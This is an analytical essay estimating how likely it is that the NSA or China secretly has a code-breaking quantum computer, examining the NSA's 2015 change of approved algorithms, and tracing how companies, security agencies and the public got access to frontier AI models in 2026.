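Superconducting chips work only near absolute zero, so they must be kept inside refrigerators. IBM's Condor chip has 1,121 qubits. If one refrigerator could hold that many, half a million qubits would fill about 450 refrigerators, and the builder would also have to link the chips. In the standard form of error correction, about half of the physical qubits only check the others, and the machine reads them about once a microsecond. The control electronics would have to process about 250 billion readings a second and react to them within about ten microseconds.

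No one has published a cost for such a machine. If each refrigerator, with its chips and electronics, cost $5 million, the equipment would cost about $2.2 billion, or 28 times the whole budget of Penetrating Hard Targets. The NSA could afford that over several years, but the purchases would be harder to hide than the payments, because suppliers would notice an unknown customer who wanted hundreds of refrigerators. *Quantum Computing* (Weinstein and Rodenburg, 2025), a paper for the US intelligence agencies, names materials for cryocoolers and lasers as supplies that the country needs to secure.

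The people might be even harder to hide. The project would need experts in chip-making, extreme cold, fast electronics and error correction, probably hundreds of them, from a field that Gidney calls tiny. But the NSA has a head start, because it has funded academic groups for decades and already has researchers working under classified contracts.

An atomic machine would be easier to hide. It needs lasers, vacuum chambers and control equipment rather than hundreds of refrigerators, and 26,000 atoms take up almost no space. If the NSA does have a secret quantum computer, it is probably an atomic one, though it would be slow.

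A company might also build such a machine first and let the NSA use it before telling anyone else. Google already briefed the US government on its elliptic-curve estimates before publishing them, according to *The Coming CRQC Blackout* (Ivezic, 2026).

### Why the NSA pays for open research

In October 2024 Gilbert Herrera, the NSA's research director, said that a quantum computer could, at worst, become "an economic weapon of mass destruction". He said the agency funds research towards one to judge what is possible and when, so that it can prepare (The Washington Times, 2024).

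Herrera doubted that a useful machine would arrive soon. He said public forecasts were often more optimistic than what he heard from scientists and engineers in technical discussions. More than 20 years earlier, he had taken part in a meeting at Los Alamos that produced road maps for eight kinds of quantum computer. A decade after the projected dates, researchers had met few of the road maps' significant goals. Herrera also thought the field lacked a theory of how qubits behave as manufactured devices, comparable to the physics that guides chip-makers, so engineers had to rely more on trial and error.

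A research director with a secret machine could have given the same speech. The NSA's spending tells us rather more. On June 30, 2026, it launched an initiative called QuantumEAGLe with the US Army's research office. Ligon (2026), in *NSA, DEVCOM Army Research Office Launch QuantumEAGLe Initiative*, lists five aims:

- Work closely with quantum companies.
- Help them draw up commercial road maps.
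- Improve the supply of specialised parts.
- Find useful algorithms and better error correction.
- Fund basic research on qubits.

An NSA official called it "a significant expansion" of the agency's quantum computing work.

An agency that already had a code-breaking machine might want American suppliers for the next one. But it would have less need to fund basic work on qubit performance, and helping companies would shorten its lead. The initiative is therefore weak evidence that the NSA has no such machine. However, the initiative could also give a secret project good cover, since it would make the NSA's purchases of quantum computer parts unsurprising.

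### China's less visible programme

China's government reveals less about its research, so outsiders are less likely to notice a hidden machine there. Ivezic cites a finding by the research institute MERICS that Chinese institutions hold the passports of strategically important scientists. He also cites a US congressional commission, which said in November 2025 that it assumes China is pursuing a code-breaking machine while hiding where its most advanced programmes are. That assumption is prudent for defence planners, but it is not evidence that China has built such a machine.

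China faces the same gap. Weinstein and Rodenburg wrote in January 2025 that US industry led in quantum computing, with China "not far behind". Some analysts have suggested that Chinese papers trail real capability by 18 to 24 months, a figure that Ivezic could not verify. Even if it is right, two years of progress at the recent public pace would not close the gap. In November 2026 Google's researchers were still reporting work on up to 105 qubits, the same number as in December 2024, although they could do more with them. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Tuoyuan announced a target of 100 logical qubits, with no date. That target is about equal to the public record elsewhere, so it does not suggest a large hidden lead, though a secret state laboratory could be ahead of a company.

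China would also need refrigerators or lasers, control electronics and hundreds of specialists. It could buy more of this equipment from domestic suppliers whose order books foreigners never see. Outsiders should therefore take less reassurance from finding no sign of a Chinese machine than from finding no sign of an American one.

### When researchers stop publishing

In *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"*, Aaronson warned in late 2025 that researchers would at some point stop publishing detailed estimates of what it takes to break real ciphers. He compared this to 1940, when Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated how much uranium a bomb would need and told only the British authorities. "For all we know, that point may have been passed already," he wrote. A similar gap in the journals led Flerov to infer an atomic bomb project.

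Google partly stopped a few months later, when its March 2026 paper on elliptic curves gave the size of the attack but withheld the circuits, the step-by-step instructions that a quantum computer would follow. The researchers argued that knowing the size would help defenders plan, but that publishing the circuits could help attackers. To support their claim, they used a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing why. They wrote a program that takes a secret circuit and checks that it correctly adds points on the curve, the main step in the attack, for 9,000 random inputs. They then published a proof that their circuit had passed.

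Google did not keep its secret for long. *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) explains that an earlier Google paper had already described a key trick for multiplication. About two months after Google's announcement, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) presented circuits that needed similar resources. Meanwhile, another team had used bugs in Google's checking program to forge a proof that the attack needed no Toffoli gates, which is impossible. Google fixed the bugs, and Gidney concluded, "We should just publish openly."

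Gidney had found the improvement about a year before Schrottenloher published his version, so Google held that lead even though its own announcement showed others where to look. A government laboratory that announced nothing might have kept the secret for longer. But the secret was a more efficient way to use a machine that nobody is publicly known to have built, so it is hardly evidence that anybody had one.

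Ivezic, who runs a consultancy on quantum security, expects companies and governments to draw the opposite lesson from Gidney's and publish nothing. He also reports rumours that at least a couple of companies are already withholding results, but says he can't verify them. His best argument is that outsiders can track orders for refrigerators and lasers, but the remaining work includes better error-correction software, which doesn't show up in customs data. The largest ratio in the comparison of public machines is for the length of a computation, which is partly a software problem.

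Researchers were still publishing work on quantum attacks in late 2026. Häner, Tripier and colleagues (2026), at the quantum computing company IonQ, published improvements to Schrottenloher's circuits, and new estimates for RSA appeared in October and November. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on November 30 that slightly weakens two post-quantum standards. These papers show that withholding results is not yet the norm, but they can't show what any particular laboratory has held back.

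### Stolen bitcoin and sudden deadlines

Anyone with a bitcoin's private key can spend it, and early transactions recorded the matching public key on the blockchain, bitcoin's public ledger. About 1.7 million bitcoin, nearly 9% of the total, have public keys exposed this way. Many of these coins have not moved for years, and some cannot be moved to a safer address because their owners have lost the private keys. A quantum computer that could break 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography could work out the private keys and take the coins. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* therefore raises the possibility that an early machine "may first be detected on the blockchain rather than announced".

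Renewed activity in a single long-inactive wallet would be weak evidence of a quantum computer, because the owner may have found the key. If dozens of unrelated early wallets were emptied within a few weeks, a quantum computer would be a serious explanation, although a flaw in old wallet software could also be the cause.

The lack of such a theft would mostly show that no criminal has the machine. An intelligence agency that took the coins would risk revealing its secret for money it doesn't need. If an agency with a working machine had a one in a hundred chance of taking them, seeing no theft would multiply the odds that it has the machine by 0.99, which barely changes them.

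Outsiders also may not see smaller codes broken before larger ones. Google's researchers warn that a laboratory might solve its main engineering problems before publicly breaking even a 32-bit curve, then break a 256-bit one soon afterwards. They also think the most advanced teams are unlikely to publish demonstrations of code-breaking.

A sudden deadline can reveal private knowledge. Google set itself a 2029 deadline for moving to post-quantum cryptography before it published its elliptic-curve estimates, and Ivezic took this as a sign that the company knew more than it had published. Gidney's account supports that inference, since he had found the more efficient attack months before the paper came out. The deadline was therefore evidence of an unpublished discovery, but it gave no good reason to think Google had a secret quantum computer. The NSA's surprise announcement about quantum computers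 in 2015 raised similar suspicions. When the agency called for a faster change of encryption in December 2026, it cited discoveries that AI companies had disclosed.

### How a careful agency would avoid notice

An agency could break the keys to traffic it had already recorded, without touching the target's computers or forging a signature that someone might later examine. It could keep its researchers publishing on harmless topics, buy equipment through contractors who already build quantum computers, and leave official deadlines unchanged. It could also tell the people who use the decrypted messages that the information came from an informant.

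The machine's low speed would make it easier to keep secret. At 2.66 days per key, a million-qubit computer could break about 137 RSA-2048 keys a year. A machine that took 18 to 23 minutes per elliptic-curve key could break between 23,000 and 29,000 a year. The leaked VPN documents, by contrast, set a target of 100,000 keys an hour. An agency with a single machine would have to save it for its most important targets, so few people would need to know about it.

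A careful agency would avoid most of these signs, so their absence is weak evidence against a secret machine. The better evidence comes from the years needed to build one, when the agency would have had to hire and buy on a large scale.

### How likely a secret machine is

Computers that use atoms as qubits offer a better argument for a secret machine than the leaked documents do. The number of atoms in the largest public array is within a factor of about 2.4 of the number needed in the most compact designs for a code-breaking machine. Such a machine could fit in an ordinary-looking lab, and much of the remaining work is engineering that leaves no public trace. The NSA has the motive and decades of contact with the best researchers, and code-breaking agencies have kept mathematical discoveries secret for years.

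However, the NSA would have had to go from aiming to control two qubits in 2013 to controlling tens or hundreds of thousands, with error rates that nobody has shown in public. Several large companies and many universities, trying different types of hardware, are still far from this. Earlier secret leads in cryptography came from ideas that a few people could work out on paper, so they are a poor precedent for such difficult engineering. In 2026, the NSA was still paying companies to solve basic problems with qubits and parts.

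As of December 5, 2026, a reasonable estimate of the chance that the NSA has a quantum computer able to break RSA-2048 or 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography is about 1%. This assumes starting odds of 1 to 20, based on the agency's motives and record, which seems generous. If the hiring and buying for such a machine had an 80% chance of coming to light, hearing of nothing lowers the odds to 1 to 100. The chance seems similar for China, where a machine would be easier to hide but publicly known work is slightly less advanced. The NSA is much more likely, probably more likely than not, to know an unpublished way to reduce the computing resources such an attack needs.

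The 1% figure could soon be out of date. Weinstein and Rodenburg extrapolated from progress in public quantum computers and found that they would be able to break RSA-2048 only around 2055 to 2060, or by 2035 on optimistic assumptions. But they assumed an attack would need about a trillion gates, and the newest attack uses fewer than a billion Toffoli gates, so these dates are probably too late. In June 2026 Gidney put the chance of a code-breaking machine "within years" at between 10% and 50%. In a comment on Aaronson's post, he put the chance that some group would reduce the error rate of basic logical operations to one in a trillion before 2030 at over 90%.

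## The NSA's unexplained change of approved algorithms in 2015

The NSA publishes a list of the algorithms it approves for US national security systems, so outsiders can look for signs of secret knowledge in changes to it. In August 2015 the agency announced that it would move to post-quantum cryptography, told suppliers who had not yet adopted elliptic curves not to spend heavily on doing so, and dropped an elliptic curve called P-256. In *A riddle wrapped in a curve*, the cryptographer Matthew Green called the reason for these changes "one of the great mysteries of the year 2015".

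### What the NSA changed

In 2005 the NSA introduced Suite B, its earlier list of approved algorithms, whose only public-key methods used elliptic curves. The curve P-256 was enough for Secret information, but Top Secret information needed P-384, which has longer keys. Government agencies and companies were slow to switch, so in 2010 the NSA also allowed RSA and Diffie-Hellman with 2048-bit numbers for Secret information. It planned to stop allowing them on October 1, 2015, according to Pomcor's *NSA’s FAQs Demystify the Demise of Suite B*. Two months before that date, it replaced Suite B with a new list, now known as CNSA 1.0.

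| Method | Suite B, Secret | Suite B, Top Secret | CNSA 1.0, up to Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curves | P-256 (128 bits of security) | P-384 (192 bits) | P-384 (192 bits) |
| RSA and Diffie-Hellman | 2048-bit (112 bits), until October 2015 | Not allowed | 3072-bit (128 bits) |
| AES encryption | AES-128 (128 bits) | AES-256 (256 bits) | AES-256 (256 bits) |
| SHA hash functions | SHA-256 (128 bits) | SHA-384 (192 bits) | SHA-384 (192 bits) |

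The NSA had promoted elliptic curves for 20 years. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) describes a standards meeting in December 1995 at which RSA supporters were casting doubt on the curves. NSA representatives usually stayed silent at such meetings, but this time the representative left to make a phone call and came back with permission to say that the curves were secure enough for every US government agency. In 2003 the NSA paid $25 million to license 26 patents on elliptic-curve methods.

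The NSA's revised announcement, *Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite*, explained that because of progress in quantum computing, elliptic curves were "not the long term solution many once hoped". But no public quantum computer was close to breaking the encryption in use. According to Schneier's *NSA Plans for a Post-Quantum World*, the largest number one had factored was 143. Koblitz and Menezes add that Shor's method had factored only 15 and 21, in simplified demonstrations that relied on knowing the answer in advance. A large quantum computer would also break P-384, RSA and Diffie-Hellman, all of which the NSA kept.

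### A quantum breakthrough

If the NSA had made a quantum breakthrough, or feared that a rival had, it would probably have spent heavily on quantum research and hurried its users away from every vulnerable method. Instead, it told many of them to wait. Koblitz and Menezes also point out that, according to the Snowden documents, little of the agency's budget went to quantum research. Those documents date from 2013 or earlier, so they would not cover a more recent breakthrough, but two years is a short time to get from two qubits to a code-breaking machine.

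Koblitz and Menezes considered whether the NSA might have expected 3072-bit RSA to resist quantum computers for longer than elliptic curves because RSA keys are longer. They doubted the extra time would be long enough to plan around. A corporate head of security research told them that once a quantum computer could break P-384, breaking RSA would be "just a matter of money".

In its *Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite and Quantum Computing FAQ* of January 2016, the NSA said it did not know if or when a code-breaking quantum computer would exist. But a new algorithm could take 20 years to reach all its systems, equipment often stayed in use for 30 years or more, and many secrets had to be protected for as long. Public forecasts at the time gave a practical quantum computer about an even chance of arriving within 15 years, so the NSA had good reason to start planning even if it had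 no secret knowledge. Quantum computers are much worse at breaking encryption based on large keys shared in advance, so the NSA also advised users with long-lived secrets to add a layer of it, which is a sensible precaution if the danger is decades away.

### A secret attack on elliptic curves

Some people suspected that the NSA had rigged the P-256 and P-384 curves when its mathematicians generated them around 1997. For each curve, the mathematicians put a number called a seed through a hash function and used the output to define the curve. The hash function prevented anyone from choosing a weak curve first and then finding its seed, but an agency that knew of a secret weakness could have tried different seeds until one produced a weak curve.

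Koblitz and Menezes calculated that if the NSA could try about 2<sup>48</sup> (280 trillion) seeds, roughly 2<sup>209</sup> of the 2<sup>257</sup> possible curves would have to be weak for it to find one. They thought it very unlikely that outside researchers had missed such a large family of weak curves since 1997. Green, quoted in Garret's *Abandoning ECC* (2015), concluded that if so many curves were weak, people would have reason to doubt elliptic curves in general, and replacing the NSA's curves with others would not be enough.

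Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange later described a cleverer search that would need only 2<sup>61</sup> weak curves. Koblitz and Menezes agreed that they had overstated the difficulty but calculated that this search would still have taken at least 2<sup>86</sup> operations, almost certainly too many for the NSA in 1997.

In October 2026 researchers at Anthropic worked out how the NSA had made the seeds. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) explains that Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician responsible, remembered hashing a humorous English sentence but had actually used a date. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a prize for the answer, checked the result and paid the prize. This removes the main reason to suspect rigging. Rigging would have been a poor explanation for the 2015 change anyway, because the NSA had made P-384 the same way and kept it on the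 approved list.

A faster attack on all elliptic curves would fit the new list better. If the NSA knew an attack whose number of steps was the cube root of the number of points on the curve, rather than the square root, P-256 would have about 85 bits of security and P-384 would have 128. RSA and Diffie-Hellman with 3072-bit numbers also have 128 bits, so every public-key method on the new list would be equally strong.

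Bernstein and Lange had published a cube-root attack in 2013, but preparing it for P-256 would take about 2<sup>171</sup> steps, far more than breaking a single key directly. Koblitz and Menezes thought it conceivable that the NSA had found a version that needed much less preparation, or that the NSA believed one might exist. The NSA had made an unexplained change to a standard before, when it corrected SHA-0. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, argues that the NSA already knew of a feasible attack on 256-bit curves.

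The rest of the new list fits this theory less well. The NSA dropped AES-128 and SHA-256 along with P-256, although an attack on elliptic curves would not affect them. It let customers keep certified products until they upgraded or replaced them, which would have been reckless if it knew of a practical attack on P-256. It also still required special approval for P-521, a larger curve that would have been an obvious precaution against an attack that might improve.

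The NSA said it had abolished the whole Secret level, which it had created for devices that could not handle longer keys, because newer devices could. Some suppliers had built products with only the Secret-level algorithms, and customers then wanted to use them for Top Secret information, which the rules did not allow. The NSA also tends to recommend only one algorithm of each broad type (Garrett, 2026, *What do we do with keys?*), so leaving one out does not necessarily mean that it is insecure.

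According to Pomcor, the NSA made exceptions for some unclassified uses of 2048-bit RSA, 2048-bit Diffie-Hellman and SHA-256, but Pomcor lists none for P-256. This difference is slight evidence of a secret attack. The NSA attributed the exceptions to large existing systems and to equipment that could not handle longer keys. But few organisations had adopted elliptic-curve signatures by then, so there may have been less demand for a P-256 exception.

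Suppose the NSA would certainly have dropped P-256 if it knew of an attack, and had a 50% chance of dropping it otherwise, to simplify the list. Its removal would then double the odds that the NSA knew of a secret attack. Odds of 1 to 50 would rise to 1 to 25, and the removal of AES-128 and SHA-256 would lower them again.

Koblitz and Menezes also gave broader reasons to doubt that the NSA could break elliptic curves. They knew of nothing in the Snowden documents to suggest that the NSA was ahead of outside researchers, who had been studying the problem for 30 years. They also thought that the NSA would not promote a method it knew to be weak, because foreign mathematicians might find the same weakness. The second reason is a good argument against the NSA having known of a break in the 1990s, when it began promoting the curves, but a much weaker one against a discovery shortly before 2015,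 when it stopped encouraging people to adopt them.

### Attacks on RSA or post-quantum methods

Another possibility was that the NSA could break RSA and wanted others to keep using it. Koblitz and Menezes thought this somewhat more plausible than the NSA being able to break elliptic curves, because mathematicians had made major advances in factoring but none against random curves like P-256. The announcement gave slow-moving companies an excuse to stay with RSA. The NSA could have steered its own suppliers towards P-384 and hoped that everyone else would use 3072-bit RSA.

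If the NSA could break 3072-bit RSA, it should not have let RSA keys of that length protect American secrets. Instead, it approved them for Top Secret information, although Suite B had not allowed RSA for that purpose. The choice of 3072 bits is a little odd, because RSA needs 7,680 bits to match P-384's 192-bit security. The NSA said it had considered the practical limits of existing systems, although Koblitz and Menezes thought the longer keys would not be much slower. But an agency that wanted to make RSA look stronger than it was could also have asked for longer keys, so the choice of 3072 bits is poor evidence of a secret attack.

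The NSA might also have wanted the public to rush into post-quantum methods that it could break. Such methods were newer and more complicated than RSA, and attackers had already broken early versions of some of them. If this was the plan, we would expect the NSA to have pushed for quick adoption of particular methods. But in 2016 it told suppliers not to use any post-quantum method until NIST had standardised it, and said it hoped standards would be widely available within a decade.

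The NSA had more influence over those standards than the public knew. Bernstein requested NIST's records (Bernstein, 2022, *NSA, NIST, and post-quantum cryptography*), went to court over them, and has published some of what they revealed. According to *NSA-NIST-PQC FOIA highlights*, NIST's post-quantum team had more members from the NSA than from NIST, and the NSA privately argued for Kyber, the method that became ML-KEM. Bernstein is a party to the dispute and a harsh critic of both agencies. An agency would have wanted this influence whether it planned to sabotage the standard or use it. The NSA has since approved ML-KEM for its own national security systems, where a weakness that other countries could find would put American secrets at risk.

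### Misdirection

Koblitz and Menezes also considered whether the announcement was a trick to make Russia and China waste huge sums on quantum computers, much as the Cold War arms race had strained the Soviet economy. If so, the NSA would have had a reason to exaggerate how close such machines were, yet it said it did not know whether one would ever exist. Later Russian or Chinese spending on quantum computers could not settle the question, since both countries had plenty of other reasons to want one.

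The security engineer Jon Callas suggested a different trick on a cryptography mailing list. He wrote that he sometimes believed the NSA had found a problem with its elliptic curves and was using talk of quantum computers to distract people from it. Farrell (2015), in *NSA looking for quantum-computing resistant encryption*, replied that the NSA could have behaved this way even if the curves had no real problem. It would also have been a clumsy distraction, because the NSA said outright in its announcement that elliptic curves had no long-term future, which set experts looking for the reason.

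### Deadlines, budgets and reputation

The cost of switching and the October deadline explain most of what the NSA did. Without a change, users still on RSA would have had to pay to switch to elliptic curves and then, some years later, to post-quantum methods. According to the official memorandum, reproduced in *CNSS Issues Memo on Shift to Quantum-Resistant Cryptography*, the extra flexibility was meant to avoid "two major transitions in a relatively short timeframe". That would account for the timing, the return of RSA and the advice to suppliers who had not yet switched.

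NSA officials discussed their plans at a meeting that NIST lists under October 21, 2015. According to the minutes, the announcement was abrupt because of the October deadline, and the NSA felt obliged to speak first because some of its partners would otherwise have gone ahead with the switch. One slide read "Don't force elliptic curve transition (resources)". The NSA later did roughly what it had promised. It published a list of post-quantum algorithms, CNSA 2.0, in 2022, and later told users in an FAQ that longer RSA or elliptic-curve keys would not protect them from quantum computers (NSA 2024).

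An NSA official had given Koblitz and Menezes' corporate contact a similar explanation, that the agency was thinking mainly of government users with small budgets. Koblitz and Menezes were not persuaded, because the statement was public and they thought it would needlessly discourage private companies from adopting elliptic curves. However, their paper does not discuss the October deadline, which is the best explanation for the timing. The NSA later said it had put the announcement on its public website to reach as many operators and suppliers of national security systems as possible.

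The two mathematicians leaned towards a political motive, without settling on it. Unnamed sources had told them that the NSA had not given its big contractors the usual notice or consulted NIST, and had surprised even researchers in its own defensive branch, which suggested to them that the reasons might not have been technical. The discovery of the Dual EC back door had badly damaged the NSA's reputation, especially after Reuters reported that the agency had secretly paid the company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in its software. The NSA may have expected people to distrust anything more it said about elliptic curves, and decided to make a fresh start with post-quantum methods.

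This fits the NSA's absence from discussions about new curves. But the agency still said it preferred its existing curves to newer ones and kept P-384 for Top Secret information, so it only partly distanced itself. A rush to beat the deadline could also explain why it consulted so few people.

Peter Gutmann, whom Callas (2015) quotes from the same mailing list, suggested that one manager's fixation might have skewed the decision, as he had seen happen in government departments he worked with. He thought this was the least surprising explanation, but admitted that outsiders had no idea. Pomcor found the NSA's published answers convincing on almost everything, but noted that they did not explain why DSA, an older signature method, had disappeared from the list. It guessed that nobody was using DSA.

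The most likely explanation is a mix of the October deadline, tight budgets and a real plan to move to post-quantum methods, perhaps with some concern for the NSA's reputation. The announcement alone is weak evidence of a secret attack.

### An agency that both protects and attacks

NSA policy documents are hard to interpret because the agency has two jobs. In 2015 its Information Assurance Directorate protected American systems, while its signals intelligence branch broke into foreign ones. Its advice to delay the switch from RSA could have been worded the same way whether the agency was honestly trying to save money, keeping foreigners on a method it could break, or making a routine update before a deadline.

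The NSA has given people reason to suspect its advice. The Snowden documents described a programme costing about a quarter of a billion dollars a year that, among other things, tried to influence standards for commercial public-key technology so that the NSA could exploit them. But Koblitz and Menezes warn against treating the whole agency as if it had a single aim. They say its defensive branch pushed for strong security in the 1990s, when it generated the curves, and lost influence to the intelligence branch after the September 11 attacks in 2001.

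The Dual EC back door needed a secret number, so the NSA could recommend the generator and still expect it to be safe from Russia and China. But a foreign mathematician could also discover a mathematical attack on RSA or elliptic curves. The NSA's approval of a method for American Top Secret information is therefore fairly good evidence that the people who wrote the list believed it was secure.

The evidence isn't conclusive, because the NSA has a separate, secret set of algorithms, Suite A, for its most sensitive information. The people who write the public list also may not know everything their code-breaking colleagues know. In 2015, Callas wondered whether the NSA's mathematicians had finally told its defensive staff about a break they had been "sitting on".

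## Who gets frontier AI first: companies, security agencies and the public

Outsiders have to guess what the NSA knows about ciphers, but AI companies announce many of their frontier models and often describe who tested them. Outsiders can therefore work out when different groups got access to several of the best models of 2026. Company staff got access first, usually followed by government testers, then selected partners, then the public. The NSA reportedly used one powerful model that the public could not. But parts of the agency later lost access to that model's successor for a time, and federal offices got one of OpenAI's models only after the public did.

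### Four models, from first use to release

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, after a 24-hour safety review, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). In tests, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and Anthropic decided not to offer it to the public. On April 7, the company launched Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model to find flaws in important software before attackers did. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026) names Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia among the partners.

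On June 9 Anthropic launched a new model in two versions. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but separate AI systems checked the requests and passed those about hacking, biology or chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 lacked the hacking safeguards, and at first only Glasswing partners could use it. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never switched to Opus 4.8, and that in those sessions the two versions performed practically the same.

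Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both versions for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic cut off every customer, which it said it had to do to comply. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day, according to the company notice that Willison (2026) reproduced.

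OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July. Federal customers got it in August, through a business service approved under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services. Both dates come from Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, which gives only the months. Dashes in the table mark dates the article does not give.

| Model | Developer's staff | Government | Selected partners | Public |
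|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24 | Tests before April 7; reported NSA use after the launch | April 7 | Withheld |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Before June 9 | UK tests before June 9; parts of the NSA, with a gap in June | June 9 to 12, then from July 1 | Withheld |
| Claude Fable 5 | Before June 9 | US and UK tests in the weeks before June 9 | Some customers before June 9 | June 9 to 12, then from July 1 |
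| GPT-5.6 | – | August, through an approved service | – | July |

The dates give these delays:

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff to selected partners (Mythos Preview) | 42 days |
| Partners' use of Mythos Preview to the public release of Fable 5 | 63 days |
| Anthropic's first use of Mythos Preview to the public release of Fable 5 | 105 days |
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 19 days |
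| Public release of GPT-5.6 to federal availability | 1 to 57 days |

For most tasks, the public waited those 105 days for a model as good as Mythos Preview. The wait continued after June 9 for hacking, the subject that interests the NSA most, because Fable 5 passed hacking requests to a much weaker model.

Fortune reported in March, well before the launch, that Anthropic was testing Mythos Preview. Staff had begun using the model at most five weeks earlier. This is only one case, but it suggests that a powerful model is hard to keep secret once people across a company are using it. A small group of cleared officials could probably keep such a model secret for longer.

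### How the NSA got Mythos, and lost it

The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had fallen out with Anthropic early in the year. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to let it be used for mass domestic surveillance or to develop autonomous weapons. The department declared the company a supply-chain risk, Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved in March to remove Anthropic's products from military work, but the NSA kept working with the company, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

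Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* cites two unnamed sources who said the NSA was using Mythos Preview despite the dispute. One said other parts of the department were using it too. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond. Anthropic had given the model to about 40 organisations but named only 12, so an intelligence agency could be among the rest without outsiders knowing. In June, Anthropic put the number of initial partners at roughly 50 and added about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

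According to Defense One, the *New York Times* reported in August that the NSA's use of Mythos was experimental, citing current and former officials. The agency was testing the defences of US military networks and checking how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

The NSA very likely used Mythos, although the claim rests on anonymous officials. Two news organisations reported it months apart, the agency had an obvious use for the model, and nobody involved is known to have denied it. How the agency used the model is less certain, because the officials may have had reasons to describe some uses and leave out others.

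Parts of the NSA lost their access to Mythos 5. In late June, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) linked the loss to the Pentagon's dispute with the company. The headline of another version, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026), pointed to the White House instead. By August, Defense One was attributing the loss to the dispute over export controls, and it reported that the administration had since lifted the restrictions.

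The export-control explanation fits the dates best, because Anthropic had shut off both models for all customers on June 12, but it doesn't explain why only parts of the NSA lost access. Other parts may have had a separate arrangement or a copy that didn't depend on Anthropic's service, or perhaps only some offices had been using Mythos 5. These possibilities have different implications for how independent the agency is, and the public reports don't show which is correct.

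Whichever explanation is right, the episode is strong evidence against the belief that the NSA secretly has a better model than Mythos 5. If it did, losing Mythos 5 would hardly have mattered. It might still have wanted a commercial model for comparison or as cover, but it would have had less reason to keep working with a company that its own department was trying to expel.

### Three things that "access" can mean

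Reports that an agency "has access" to a model are hard to interpret, because the word covers at least three arrangements.

With a company-run service, the agency sends requests to computers that the company or its cloud provider controls. This is the quickest way to get a new model, but the company can change the model or switch it off, and may keep records of the requests. Anthropic requires all traffic on Mythos-class models to be stored for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. An intelligence officer would not want to type a target's name into such a service, although agencies may have negotiated different terms.

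The agency can also run a copy of the model on a classified network, where the company usually cannot see the requests and has a harder time cutting off the model. But somebody has to bring the model's files into a secure facility, approve the software and find enough chips to run it. The copy does not change after it arrives, so the agency can have an older model than the public unless it keeps repeating this process. The Palantir arrangement that brought Claude onto the Defense Department's classified networks worked broadly this way.

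Test access is for finding out what a model can do or whether its safeguards work. It can come before any other kind of access, and testers sometimes get a version with fewer restrictions than any customer gets. It is normally temporary and comes with rules about use. An official who has tested an unreleased model can truthfully say the government has seen it, even if no analyst has used it for intelligence work.

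Testing a model can overlap with using it. If the NSA measures a model's ability by asking it to find weaknesses in a Chinese network, the agency may also learn about those weaknesses. Defense One's summary of the *Times*' account does not make clear what the agency does with such results, and the government has not explained.

### The June order and directive

On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave the NSA a formal role in examining new models. Under Section 3, several agencies had 60 days to create secret tests of models' hacking ability. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

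Developers of covered models can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release them to "other trusted partners". Partners may get a model long before the public does, so the government's access can start more than 30 days before public release. If the order had applied to Mythos Preview, the government could have received it on March 8. That is 12 days after Anthropic's staff, 30 days before the Glasswing partners and 93 days before the public got Fable 5. Developers can also ask for a decision while they are still developing a model, and the government can help them choose the partners.

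The order explicitly does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models. Companies can decline to hand over access to a model, but they cannot opt out of the NSA's decision on whether it is covered. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that the NSA makes this decision with a test that companies can neither see nor contest. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes him and adds that officials may or may not tell developers the results.

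Three days after the order, Trump signed a directive on how security agencies should use AI. Section 4(a) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave agencies 120 days, until October 3, to change how they buy AI so that they could quickly get the best models from several companies. The stated aim was to close the "capability gap" between the AI available to the public and the AI security staff had, which is unusually direct evidence that the agencies were behind.

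Buying commercial models faster would close that gap only if the public had better ones, so the White House was in effect admitting that most security staff were behind ordinary customers. The directive was a working instruction to officials rather than a speech, and the White House had no obvious reason to pretend to be behind. But it describes the workforce as a whole. A small secret team could have had something better, and the directive also called for a classified annex within 90 days.

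Other parts of the directive show that the government depends on its suppliers and dislikes doing so. Agencies had to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company could disable or alter a system that the armed forces rely on. They also had to buy from a range of suppliers, end contracts with companies that repeatedly acted against the policy, and build secure computing centres. The directive allowed them to develop AI themselves where security or the mission made commercial products unsuitable.

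A week later, Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 to comply with a government order. This cut off the government, which the directive had been written to stop a company from doing.

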